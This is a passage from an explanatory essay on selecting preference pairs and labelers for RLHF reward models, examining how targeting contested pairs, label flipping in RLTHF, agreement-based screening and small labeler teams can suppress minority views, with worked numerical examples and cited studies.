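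*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures missing knowledge by how much several networks' estimates differ, and ambiguity in the objective by how much several people's ratings of the same item differ. A developer with one label per pair can compute only the first. The standard mathematics makes this limit easy to overlook. *RewardUQ* explains that researchers usually assume the coin flip in the Bradley–Terry formula accounts for all the randomness in the labels. Under that assumption, the scores themselves can be uncertain only through lack of knowledge, and any lasting disagreement among raters counts as chance.

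Disagreement among reward models comes closest to isolating what the models haven't learned, because models trained on many pairs that divide labelers should all give the two responses in such a pair similar scores. The gap and variance rules don't separate this missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by divided labelers. The conflict rule doesn't distinguish between labelers' slips, minority preferences and the model's mistakes.

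In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to three assumptions behind most active learning: that every item has one true label, that the labeler supplies it without error, and that all items are equally hard to label. Where people plausibly differ, a model may be right to divide its probability between two answers, so Gruber and colleagues consider it unsuitable to select items by that division alone. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, who predict how much labelers will disagree about each item and select the items where the model's uncertainty differs most from that prediction. If labelers are expected to split 60 to 40 on a pair, the pair needs no further label when the model gives the more popular response 60 percent, but it does when the model gives that response 95 percent.

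### Why easy decisions reveal so little

The best argument for targeting is that hard cases reveal more about people's preferences, rather than that it saves money. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that an observer learns almost nothing about people's preferences by watching them make clear-cut decisions.

Their running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability, given the test results, that the patient is having one. Treating a patient who is not having a heart attack incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is incurs a loss of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1 and expresses how the doctor weighs the two mistakes. The expected loss is c(1 − q) for treating and (1 − c)q for not treating. Treating is therefore at least as good as not treating when (1 −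 c)q ≥ c(1 − q), which simplifies to q ≥ c.

The doctor's preference is therefore a threshold for treatment. A doctor with c = 0.1 treats anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of a heart attack, and a doctor with c = 0.3 treats only those with at least a 30 percent chance. Both treat a patient at 99 percent and neither treats one at 1 percent, so an observer who sees only such patients cannot tell the doctors apart.

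Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. To get within 0.05 with 95 percent probability, the observer needs 74 decisions if the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and if every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

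The same holds for preference labels. A developer can't learn how labelers trade helpfulness against safety from a pair in which one response is both more helpful and safer. The developer has to show them pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer.

However, the theorem concerns a single decision maker with a single threshold. The doctors with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 agree about every patient below 10 percent or above 30 percent and disagree about everyone in between. The patients near a doctor's threshold, who reveal that doctor's preference, include the ones the two doctors disagree about. No single threshold will fit their pooled decisions, and an estimate that assumes one will depend on how many of the patients in between each doctor happened to see. Laidlaw and Russell similarly say that people may disagree about whether to quarantine a traveler who has symptoms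 but no test result, depending on how they weigh freedom against public health.

The doctors' question, whether the patient is having a heart attack, has a correct answer. In many contested pairs, though, labelers disagree about length or tone, and no later test will show which of them was right.

### A queue drawn from 10,000 pairs

This example shows how strongly the conflict rule can concentrate contested pairs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs with one label each. On 7,000 clear pairs, 95 percent of labelers would pick the same response. On the other 3,000, which are contested, labelers would split 60 to 40. Suppose also that the reward model always predicts the majority's choice.

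Labels conflict with the model on 5 percent of the clear pairs and 40 percent of the contested pairs, which puts 350 clear pairs and 1,200 contested pairs in the queue. Contested pairs make up 30 percent of the data but 77 percent of the queue. Because the model always matches the majority, every label in the queue reflects the minority's view.

This is what the developer wants for the clear pairs. Many of the 350 labels are probably slips, and a fresh labeler would pick the majority's response in about 333 cases. On the contested pairs, one fresh labeler per pair picks the majority's response 720 times and the minority's 480 times. A developer who treats the new labels as corrections will conclude that the original labelers were wrong about 720 pairs, even if those labelers all reported their preferences accurately.

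The new labels also change the apparent balance of opinion. Before relabeling, the 3,000 contested pairs had 1,800 majority labels and 1,200 minority labels. If the fresh labels replace the old ones, the totals become 2,520 and 480, so the apparent split goes from 60–40 to 84–16, because only the pairs with minority labels are relabeled. The score gap that best fits the labels grows from 0.41 to 1.66. A second round of the same procedure would leave only 192 minority labels, or 6 percent.

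These totals assume that the developer picks the fresh labelers at random. All 1,200 minority labels would survive if only members of the minority worked on the contested part of the queue, and none would if only members of the majority did.

Contested pairs would still make up most of the queue if the model did not always predict the majority's view. If it guessed at random on these pairs, half of their 3,000 labels would conflict with it, and contested pairs would make up 81 percent of the queue. But 900 of those 1,500 conflicting labels would express the majority's view, so the queue would no longer single out the minority.

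The other rules depend on how confident the model is. If it predicts 60 percent on contested pairs and 95 percent on clear ones, matching the real splits, the variances are 0.24 and 0.0475. Sampling in proportion to variance then produces a queue that is about 68 percent contested pairs. Taking the smallest gaps first selects only contested pairs until they run out. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested were about as confident on contested pairs as on clear ones. If the model predicts 80 percent on every pair, all the variances and gaps are equal, and neither rule finds contested pairs better than chance.

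| Rule for choosing 1,550 pairs | Contested share if confidence matches the split | Contested share if the model predicts 80% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 30% |
| Smallest predicted gap | 100% | 30% |
| In proportion to p(1 − p) | 68% | 30% |
| Conflict between label and model | 77% | 77% |

The conflict rule uses only the direction of the model's prediction, so overconfidence does not affect it. A confident model's scores don't show that people are divided, but the labels from those who disagree with the majority are still in the data. If the developer ranks conflicts by size, a more confident model moves those labels closer to the front of the queue.

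### Targeted human feedback at Microsoft

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a complete labeling procedure around this kind of conflict. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, had in mind companies that adapt a language model to their own needs and whose data only a few in-house experts may see. The procedure works as follows:

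1. An AI judge, GPT-4o, labels every pair, following a description of the task and the criteria for a good response.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, the developer takes the score of the response the AI judge chose and subtracts the score of the one it rejected. Ranking the pairs by this difference puts those on which the reward model firmly agrees with the AI judge at the top. Pairs without a clear pattern have differences near zero, and at the bottom the differences are negative, because the reward model contradicts the label.
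4. At the very bottom, the developer reverses the AI judge's labels without asking anyone. Human labeling starts where these automatic reversals end.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. Many doubtful pairs in the middle are left out. The cycle then starts again with a new ranking.

The researchers ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labeling 4 percent of that quarter in every round. The last reward model then labeled the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 training pairs, label accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o alone to 89.6 percent with human labels on 6 percent of the pairs, or fewer than 10,000. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with human labels on 7 percent of the pairs.

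Choosing which pairs people labeled raised accuracy per human label 15.9 times as much on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, as spreading the same number of labels at random. How the researchers used the labels afterward also mattered. In a test that started from the labels of the weaker GPT-4o mini, they turned off both the fourfold repetition that gives human labels extra weight and the removal of doubtful pairs, whose AI labels might contradict the human ones. Five rounds of human labeling then raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0 to 75.8 percent. The full procedure reached 87.7 percent.

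### The flipped labels

These accuracies are measured against a "ground truth" that the researchers describe in an appendix. They collected no new human labels for the study and instead used the ones already in the datasets, after changing many of them. To decide which to change, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels, found the pairs where it contradicted the human choice, and reversed those labels. This flipped 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR.

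Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues followed earlier work in flipping the labels. Previous research had found many incorrect labels in both datasets, and a procedure that selects hard pairs will encounter a disproportionate share of them. The researchers thought it unfair to penalize their method for errors made by overworked labelers, especially since a smaller workload should lead to fewer errors.

They also tested whether flipping helped by training one language model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, then comparing each with the model they had started from. With HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, preferred the model trained on original labels to the starting model 51.0 percent of the time, and the one trained on flipped labels 55.7 percent. On TL;DR the figures were 59.4 and 60.2 percent. The researchers concluded that flipping corrects more labels than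 it spoils.

The HH-RLHF result is good evidence that the original labels contained a lot of noise, or at least that a more uniform set of labels trains a model better. The TL;DR difference of 0.8 points is small enough to be due to chance on about 4,000 test prompts. Neither result shows whether the flipped labels were errors or minority views, because the judge was instructed to give "the ranking that the majority of humans would give", and a model that served a large minority better would have lost by that measure.

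In the example with 10,000 pairs, the same flipping would reverse all 1,550 labels in the queue. It would correct the slips among the 350 clear pairs, but it would also erase the minority's view from the 1,200 contested ones, so all 3,000 divided pairs would carry the majority's label. The real proportions in HH-RLHF are unknown because the dataset has only one label per pair.

RLTHF therefore shows that a few well-chosen labels can recover a consistent standard from an AI judge's rough approximation of it. That is valuable to a company with a house style and an expert who knows it. But the experiment cannot show how well targeting works on contested pairs, because before it began the researchers had replaced the labels that were hardest to reconcile with a single standard. It also cannot show whether two people working through the same queue would have given the same answers.

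### Errors relative to what

A reward model makes an error when its prediction differs from a reference that the developer chooses. In the example, the model's scores stay the same, but its error count depends on the reference. The model gets 1,550 pairs wrong when compared with the labels the developer collected, and none wrong when compared with the majority's preference. It gets 3,000 wrong when compared with a person who sides with the 40 percent on every contested pair and with the majority on every clear one.

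The choice is harmless when a question has a checkable answer. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) had language models solve mathematics and physics problems several times each and counted how often they reached the same answer. Problems with inconsistent answers went to an oracle, a labeler presumed to be right. Because a model can also repeat a wrong answer with full confidence, the oracle received some consistently answered problems too, those that differed most from the ones the model had verifiably solved. This search for confident errors works here because whether an answer is correct does not depend on who checks it. After four rounds, a version of Llama 3 8B solved 43.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 23.5 percent, compared with 34.6 percent when the researchers chose problems at random.

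In preference labeling experiments, researchers often use a fixed judge instead of human labelers. Yang and colleagues used another reward model, partly because human labels might be inconsistent if different people labeled different batches. They called this model "gold" but acknowledged that it was not the real ground truth. Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model to supply the labels. These are reasonable ways to run a controlled experiment, and they can show that targeting helps a model learn one judge's preferences quickly. But because each experiment has a single judge, it doesn't test whether targeting also works when the labels come from many people who disagree.

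### Conflicting evidence on selection

Even with a fixed judge, researchers have not agreed on which pairs to choose. Yang and colleagues got their best results from pairs with the smallest predicted gaps in quality, while Melikidze and colleagues did best with large gaps. Melikidze's group drew responses from 30 language models and chose pairs that could plausibly differ a lot in quality, given the uncertainty in the scores. Their method matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labels.

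The source of the responses may explain the difference. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some plainly good and some plainly bad answers, and comparing a good one with a bad one gives a clear training signal. Eight answers from the same model are more alike, so labeling a pair with a large predicted gap may add little to what the reward model has already learned.

The disagreement affects who decides hard cases. If the reward model's predictions are sound, a developer who looks for large gaps in predicted reward will mostly show labelers pairs with a clear winner. Contested pairs would then be less common in the queue than in the data. Using fewer labels does not by itself concentrate them on disputed questions, and much depends on the rule for selecting pairs.

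In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues doubt that selecting pairs is worth the trouble. They trained four small language models with direct preference optimization, using labels from AI judges ranging from a weak classifier to the GPT-5 family. They compared random pairs with a method that picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Selection did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did make training more stable for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With two of the judges, that model lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on general ability tests when trained on random pairs, mostly because some runs collapsed, but almost nothing when trained on selected pairs.

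The study tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so other methods might still work. The extra computing time also matters less if each round has to wait for human labelers. Still, the results give developers reason to doubt that carefully selected pairs are necessarily better than random ones.

Other recent results are much more favorable. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels could eventually match a billion. Choosing informative comparisons was only one of several changes behind the gain; another was updating the models continuously as labels arrived. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a selection method with a theoretical guarantee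 on how many labels a particular problem requires, which its authors believe to be the first of its kind.

If such gains hold up with human labelers, each answer will also matter more. When 20,000 labels achieve the same result as 200,000, each label has on average ten times the influence, whether it reflects careful judgment, a passing mood or a misclick.

### Agreement on the selected items

Direct evidence on whether people agree less about targeted items is scarce, and some of the clearest comes from a small study outside AI training. *On Using Active Learning and Self-Training when Mining Performance Discussions* (Borg, Lennerstad and colleagues, 2017) describes an effort to build a program that could find posts about the performance of software components on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Two of the researchers took turns labeling posts as relevant or not. They started without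 active learning. Then, in each of 16 rounds, the program picked the 100 posts closest to the boundary between its two categories for them to label.

Halfway through, 12 senior researchers labeled 66 posts near the boundary, two people to a post, using written criteria that the team had refined over eight rounds. The two labels matched on 37 posts, or 56 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.126.

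At the end, the two main labelers both labeled 50 posts drawn at random from those already labeled, most of which the program had selected. They agreed on 29, with an alpha of 0.028, barely above chance. They had expected to do better, since they had discussed their decisions after every round.

Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreements well, because each labeler was fairly consistent over time. One repeated their earlier label on 18 of 20 posts, and the other on 24 of 30. In most disagreements, at least one labeler reported being very uncertain, but in several both were confident. They also read the criteria differently. One counted more posts about implementation details and fine-tuning of components, while the other was more willing to include posts about qualities other than performance.

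Borg and colleagues never measured agreement on posts chosen entirely at random, so part of the disagreement may have arisen because the category was vague for all posts. Sorting forum posts is also a different task from choosing between two chatbot responses. The results fit the view that targeting selects cases people disagree about, but they do not show how much of the disagreement it caused.

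More labeling did not resolve the borderline cases either. After 16 rounds, there were more labeled posts near the boundary, and the programs were slightly less accurate. The two labelers' labels differed so much that the researchers hesitated to combine them and trained a separate program on each person's labels. Among roughly 13,700 posts that nobody had labeled, one labeler's program marked 716 as relevant and the other's marked 259. Borg and colleagues attribute the difference to one labeler's broader reading of the criteria, though the labelers had also started from different sets of posts, which may account for some of it.

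## How screening and assignment decide who labels the queue

In the Stack Overflow study, the choice of labeler strongly affected which posts a program marked as relevant. The people who label a queue of mostly contested pairs can likewise have a large effect on the model. A developer chooses them by screening candidates for the labeler pool and then assigning pairs to people in it. Most screening methods come from tasks with one correct answer per item, and they behave differently when most pairs are contested.

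### Two approaches from 2022

An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four ways OpenAI screened candidates to label data for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings and ranked model responses by quality, and OpenAI compared both sets of answers with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech, a question OpenAI asked because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers used their judgment to choose labelers, with soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

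The standard behind such a test can change. When collecting training labels, OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed this order for the final evaluations. A labeler who agreed with the researchers under one set of priorities might have agreed with them less under the other.

Anthropic chose not to filter labelers on agreement. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers spot-checked labelers' writing instead, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They banned a small number of people for very poor work, but otherwise hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. When they later measured agreement,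 labelers matched the researchers only about 63 percent of the time, which the researchers called poor. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the contrast between the two companies as a disagreement about what labels are for, which bears on whether designers are entitled to screen for agreement.

A low agreement rate does not by itself show carelessness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent. The margins of error overlap, but a typical researcher scored against a colleague would have narrowly missed a 75 percent cutoff. Dropping the labelers with the poorest agreement did not help. Using the most common answer among three labelers did help. It matched the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent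 for a single labeler. Kaufmann and colleagues report that even after OpenAI screened labelers for InstructGPT, they agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time.

Developers now disclose little about screening, so the more recent accounts come mostly from researchers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria, agreement among labelers and agreement with experts, and says that developers use the second to keep only labelers who agree closely with the experts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Meta, write in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the industry currently relies mainly on expert inspection, in which a manager or senior labeler checks a sample of each person's work. Agreement with a chosen reference therefore still seems to be the usual test, although no developer has confirmed this for its latest models.

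### The same cutoff on different pairs

In the example with 10,000 pairs, targeting produced a queue of 350 clear pairs and 1,200 contested ones. Suppose the developer scores labelers against the majority's answers, and a typical labeler matches them on 95 percent of clear pairs and 60 percent of contested ones. Over the whole dataset, this labeler scores 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 percent. On the queue, the score is (350 × 0.95 + 1,200 × 0.60) / 1,550, or 67.9 percent.

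This labeler would therefore pass a 100-pair test with a 75 percent cutoff more than 99 percent of the time if the pairs came from the whole dataset, but about 8 percent of the time if they came from the queue.

| Labeler | Whole dataset | Queue | Clear pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority on 80% of contested pairs | 90.5% | 83.4% | 95% |
| Sides with the majority on 60% | 84.5% | 67.9% | 95% |
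| Sides with the majority on 40% | 78.5% | 52.4% | 95% |
| Picks at random without reading | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A careful labeler who often sides with the minority scores almost the same on the queue as someone who clicks at random. To reach a 75 percent cutoff on the whole dataset, a careful labeler needs to side with the majority on only 28 percent of contested pairs. To reach the same cutoff on the queue, the labeler needs to side with the majority on 69 percent of them.

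Suppose half the candidates side with the majority on 80 percent of contested pairs and half on 40 percent, for an average of 60. All the candidates would pass a test on the whole dataset, but only the 80 percent group would pass a test on the queue. That group would give the majority's answer on 960 of the queue's 1,200 contested pairs, while an unscreened group would do so on 720. If the new labels replace the old ones, 92 percent of all labels on contested pairs will favor the majority, compared with 84 percent without screening.

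The labelers who pass are those who agree most with the reference answers, whatever those answers are. If the developer's researchers favored the minority's answer on every contested pair and scored labelers against their own choices, the two halves would score 37 and 68 percent on the queue, and nobody would reach 75 percent. If the developer kept the best scorers anyway, it would keep the half that failed the other test.

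Labelers working through a live queue also see different pairs. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) points out that this makes an agreement threshold hard to set. Someone who gets more contested pairs will score lower than an equally careful labeler who gets fewer.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review of data labeling, argues that high agreement requires eliminating the labelers or labels that diverge. This is too strong as a general rule, because easier items and clearer instructions also raise agreement. But targeting the reward model's errors removes most of the easy items, and clearer instructions can mean researchers decide the hard cases themselves.

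*BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, took the second route. It hired 70 full-time workers, who disagreed with the researchers for the first two weeks about which responses were harmless. They differed over whether correctness should count and how an assistant should handle gun control and marijuana legalization. Much of the early data was unusable. The researchers then split the judgment into 14 categories of harm, and agreement rose by about 15 percent.

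Their written guide answers many disputed questions in advance. It treats strong opinions on political topics as unsafe and ranks the more neutral of two similarly safe responses higher. It lists "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" as an example of inciting crime or violence. Workers can all apply that rule whether or not they believe it is right, so their agreement rate reveals little about their own views.

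### Checking care without checking opinion

Some labelers click without reading, and a developer needs a way to find them. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common filters on fairly subjective tasks. Many such filters look for people who label in unusual ways, but most of the spammers gave a mix of answers similar to that of good labelers, and those who could be reliably identified tended to repeat a fixed pattern. Spammers were often less random than honest labelers, so filters meant to remove them could instead remove people with minority opinions.

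The last column of the table suggests that clear pairs make a better test. On these pairs, every careful labeler scores 95 percent regardless of opinion, while the random clicker still scores 50. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses economic theory to reach a similar conclusion about golden questions, which are items with known answers that a company mixes into ordinary work. Their answers should be close to certain, and they should look like the other items. In experiments with preference data, such questions revealed labelers' behavior better than a standard survey check, which tells people to pick a particular answer.

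Targeting makes golden questions harder to use because it removes the clear pairs they would come from. The developer has to add some clear pairs back and pay for labels that barely improve the reward model. Clear pairs may also stand out among hard ones, and a labeler who notices them can read them carefully and rush the rest.

Liu and colleagues show with a simple model why contested pairs make such poor tests. Let η be the share of pairs that a labeler reads carefully, and suppose the labeler flips a coin on the rest. Let p be the chance that a careful labeler picks response A, and q the chance that the expert does. Then

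P(labeler agrees with expert) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

On clear pairs, where p and q are both 0.95, a fully careful labeler agrees with the expert 90.5 percent of the time. On contested pairs, where both are 0.6, that falls to 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent that a labeler flipping a coin would get on either kind. Measuring a labeler's diligence with the same precision therefore takes at least 400 times as many contested pairs as clear ones.

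Real datasets fall between these extremes. For three of the four that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would require inspecting 100 to 500 pairs per labeler, because most of the comparisons were close. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could be half a week's labels. A company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling, but it would still need a way to assess them.

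One proposed screening test is to show labelers some of the same pairs twice. Someone answering at random repeats their first answer half the time, while a careful labeler nearly always does, whichever response they prefer. The test needs no expert or gold label. The two Stack Overflow labelers, who were each fairly self-consistent but rarely agreed with each other, would both have done well.

This test has a weakness on hard cases. Liu and colleagues assume that a careful labeler wavers equally often on every pair, but people without a settled preference probably waver most on the hard pairs that fill the queue. A strict consistency test would penalize them and favor anyone with a simple habit, such as always picking the longer response. Spammers who repeat a fixed pattern would also pass. Swapping the order of the responses exposes someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone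 who always picks the longer response.

### Paying for quality

A company can also tie pay to these checks. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a cutoff with pay that rises steadily with the score. They measure how far each scheme falls short of the ideal, in which the company could observe effort directly. With n checked pairs, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and like 1/n under rising pay. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many checks under rising pay and several times more than that under the bonus. Both rates also depend on how much each check reveals. A check reveals very little if it compares a labeler with an expert on a contested pair.

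In their model, labelers choose only how often to pay attention. Real labelers can also learn what the expert who checks their work likes. If pay depends on matching that expert, a labeler who prefers the shorter answer but knows the expert likes detail earns more by picking the longer one. The developer then collects predictions of the expert's taste and may mistake them for independent preferences. Repeated pairs and golden questions with clear answers both reward attention without creating this incentive.

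### How few people a queue needs

Targeting reduces the number of labels a developer buys, and so the number of people needed to provide them. Xu and colleagues used about 9,700 human labels for a dataset of 161,000 pairs in RLTHF, Microsoft's targeted labeling procedure. At 500 labels per person, that would take about 20 people, compared with about 320 to label every pair by hand.

Each round of the procedure uses only about 1,600 human labels, enough work for three or four people. Training repeats each label four times, so one person's 500 labels count as 2,000 examples. Those labels also influence which pairs enter the next round's queue.

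A small team can easily differ from the pool it is drawn from. Suppose 40 percent of available labelers consistently take the minority's side on contested pairs. They would outnumber the other labelers on about 13 percent of randomly chosen teams of 20, but on only roughly one in ten thousand teams of 320.

Labeling was also concentrated before targeting. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 percent of the data. If that share held for the full dataset, they would have averaged more than 6,000 comparisons each. Two people working at that volume could label the entire RLTHF queue. When anyone can take the next task, the fastest workers have the most influence on the data. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, produced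 data much faster than those on Upwork and supplied about 80 percent of it.

Models can pick up the habits of such prolific workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences. Telling a language model who had written each example raised its accuracy on all three. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent. One of the other two gains could be due to chance. The model could also recognize some writers from the text alone, including one who had written 24 percent of OpenBookQA.

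The researchers then tested models on examples by writers whose work was missing from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five such groups of writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random examples. To find out whether prolific writers had written harder questions, the researchers moved some of each writer's examples into the training data. In two of the datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so much of the difficulty had come from writing habits the models hadn't been trained on. Accuracy changed little in the third dataset, which was far larger and less dominated by a few writers.

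A preference labeler leaves fewer traces than a writer, because a choice between two responses contains none of the labeler's own words. A reward model could still learn one busy labeler's dislike of bullet points. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on data from people who did not contribute to the training data, which would suit a targeted queue well. If a reward model predicts the choices of the 20 labelers it was trained on much better than those of 20 others, it has learned something particular to that team.

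### Fatigue and shared conditions

Labelers may also choose differently when they are tired or distressed, and a queue without easy pairs gives them little relief. The evidence for this in preference labeling is weak. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, present the effect as a hypothesis and acknowledge that most of what is known about strain comes from content moderators. They suspect that strained labelers favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In OpenAI's labeler survey, reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 18 of 19 respondents found the work enjoyable and six found it repetitive, but they were not labeling a queue of hard pairs.

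The statistical part of the argument is sound and doesn't depend on fatigue. If a fifth of labels come from people whose circumstances make them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response, the overall rate of picking it rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer buys. Agreement checks may miss the shift, since everyone working under the same conditions shifts in the same direction.

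Shared conditions also make a team less varied than the same number of independent people. For N people in groups of n whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent people is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 labelers in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 48 independent people. With the same correlation, a single team of 20 is equivalent to about seven. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among preference labelers.

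### Choosing a person for each item

Most projects assign items to labelers at random. This treats labelers equally, but it also means that most labels express the majority's view. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, make assignment a separate step in active learning. In each round, their algorithm selects a batch of items, either at random or by the model's uncertainty. It then chooses one person to label each item, adds the new labels to the training data and retrains the model. They compared random assignment with three other strategies:

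- Label minority picks the person who has most often given whichever label is currently rarest in the data.
- Semantic diversity picks the person whose previous items were least like the new one.
- Representation diversity picks the person whose labeling history differs most from those of the other available people.

Inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare, the researchers also measured the model's performance on the tenth of labelers it predicted worst. Their best results came from DICES, a set of 990 conversations with a chatbot. Its 172 labelers judged whether the chatbot's responses were safe, with about 73 labelers per conversation. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well predictions match labels across all categories. A perfect score is 100.

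| Training data from DICES | Match with majority | Match with worst-off labelers | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without active learning | 59.0 | 12.3 | none |
| Random conversations, all labels | 59.1 | 13.3 | 0.1% |
| Uncertain conversations, all labels | 46.2 | 11.7 | 0.1% |
| Uncertain conversations, random assignment | 53.2 | 16.7 | 36.8% |
| Uncertain conversations, semantic diversity | 63.1 | 18.4 | 38.2% |
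| Uncertain conversations, representation diversity | 58.9 | 16.9 | 30.0% |

Targeting uncertain conversations without choosing labelers produced a score of 46.2, compared with 59.1 for random conversations. Both models had used 99.9 percent of the labels by the time the researchers scored them, so they had learned from practically the same data. The difference probably reflects the order of training or chance, especially with only about 99 conversations in each test set.

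Semantic diversity raised the score for the worst-off labelers from 12.3 with the full data to 18.4. Random assignment alone raised it to 16.7, so choosing people deliberately accounts for less than a third of the gain. Each round's batch was also large enough to include every training conversation, so the DICES experiment tests who should label, but not how assignment works with a targeted queue.

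Always asking the most unusual person can lead a developer to conclude that people are more divided than they are. Van der Meer and colleagues checked whether the labels collected for each conversation were about as divided as the full set of labels. By the end, this was true of 57 to 64 percent of conversations under three of the strategies, but only 17 percent under representation diversity.

Assignment made little difference on the other two datasets. In one, 23 people labeled tweets for moral content, with about four labels per tweet. In the other, about 8,000 people rated social media comments for aspects of hate speech, with about three ratings per comment. Because the experiments reused existing labels, the algorithm could choose only among the three or four people who had already labeled an item. Labelers disagreed a lot about whether a comment dehumanizes people, and every method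 scored zero on that question for the worst-off labelers.

Uncertainty sampling also caused problems on the tweets. It kept selecting tweets already in the training data for more labels, because the model's predictions for them remained uncertain. The labelers disagreed about those tweets, so more labels could not remove the uncertainty, and at first the model became worse at predicting individual people's labels. A developer who keeps returning contested pairs to the queue could waste labels in the same way.

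*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) uses a model with a separate output for each labeler. The model predicts each labeler's answer on an item, so it can estimate how divided the group is. These estimates matched real disagreement much better than those of a single-output model, which is encouraging because ordinary reward models failed to identify divided pairs.

Wang and Plank tested this on two hate speech datasets, one with six labelers and one with 18. Performance leveled off after training on about 30 percent of the labels. By then, one selection rule had reached an F1 score of 52.3 against the majority vote, compared with 55.8 for training on all of them. In preliminary tests, asking every available labeler about fewer items generally worked better than asking one random labeler about more. This differs from van der Meer's approach of asking one person per item, but with six labelers it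 is practical to ask them all.

Neither team worked with preference pairs, and both simulated the process with existing labels. ACTOR also requires the developer to know who gave each label and to keep the same people long enough to model them, which is difficult with short contracts. Wang and Plank leave open whether the disagreement their model learns from one group would match another group's.

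Assignment is also limited to people who passed the screening. In the example with two halves, a 75 percent cutoff on the queue leaves only labelers who side with the majority on 80 percent of contested pairs, so no assignment strategy could find someone who usually sides with the minority.

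## Whether labelers' backgrounds change the answers

Screening labelers on agreement selects them by how they answer. If answers vary with age, gender, ethnicity, country or politics, screening also changes which groups label the queue. How much this matters depends on how strongly those traits correlate with answers, especially on contested pairs.

Research can measure how much groups of labelers differ on average and, separately, how well a trait predicts a particular person's answers. Whether a group is owed a voice in how a chatbot behaves is a moral question that these findings cannot settle.

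In one conversation, a user typed "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 36 percent of 25 White labelers and 70 percent of 23 Black labelers judged this exchange unsafe. The average difference is large, but race is still a mediocre predictor of a person's answer. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 people would be right for 25 of them, while guessing "unsafe" only for the Black labelers would be right for 32 and still wrong for one person in three. Black Americans might also have a special claim to be asked about lynching even if the two groups had answered identically.

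### Safety ratings in DICES

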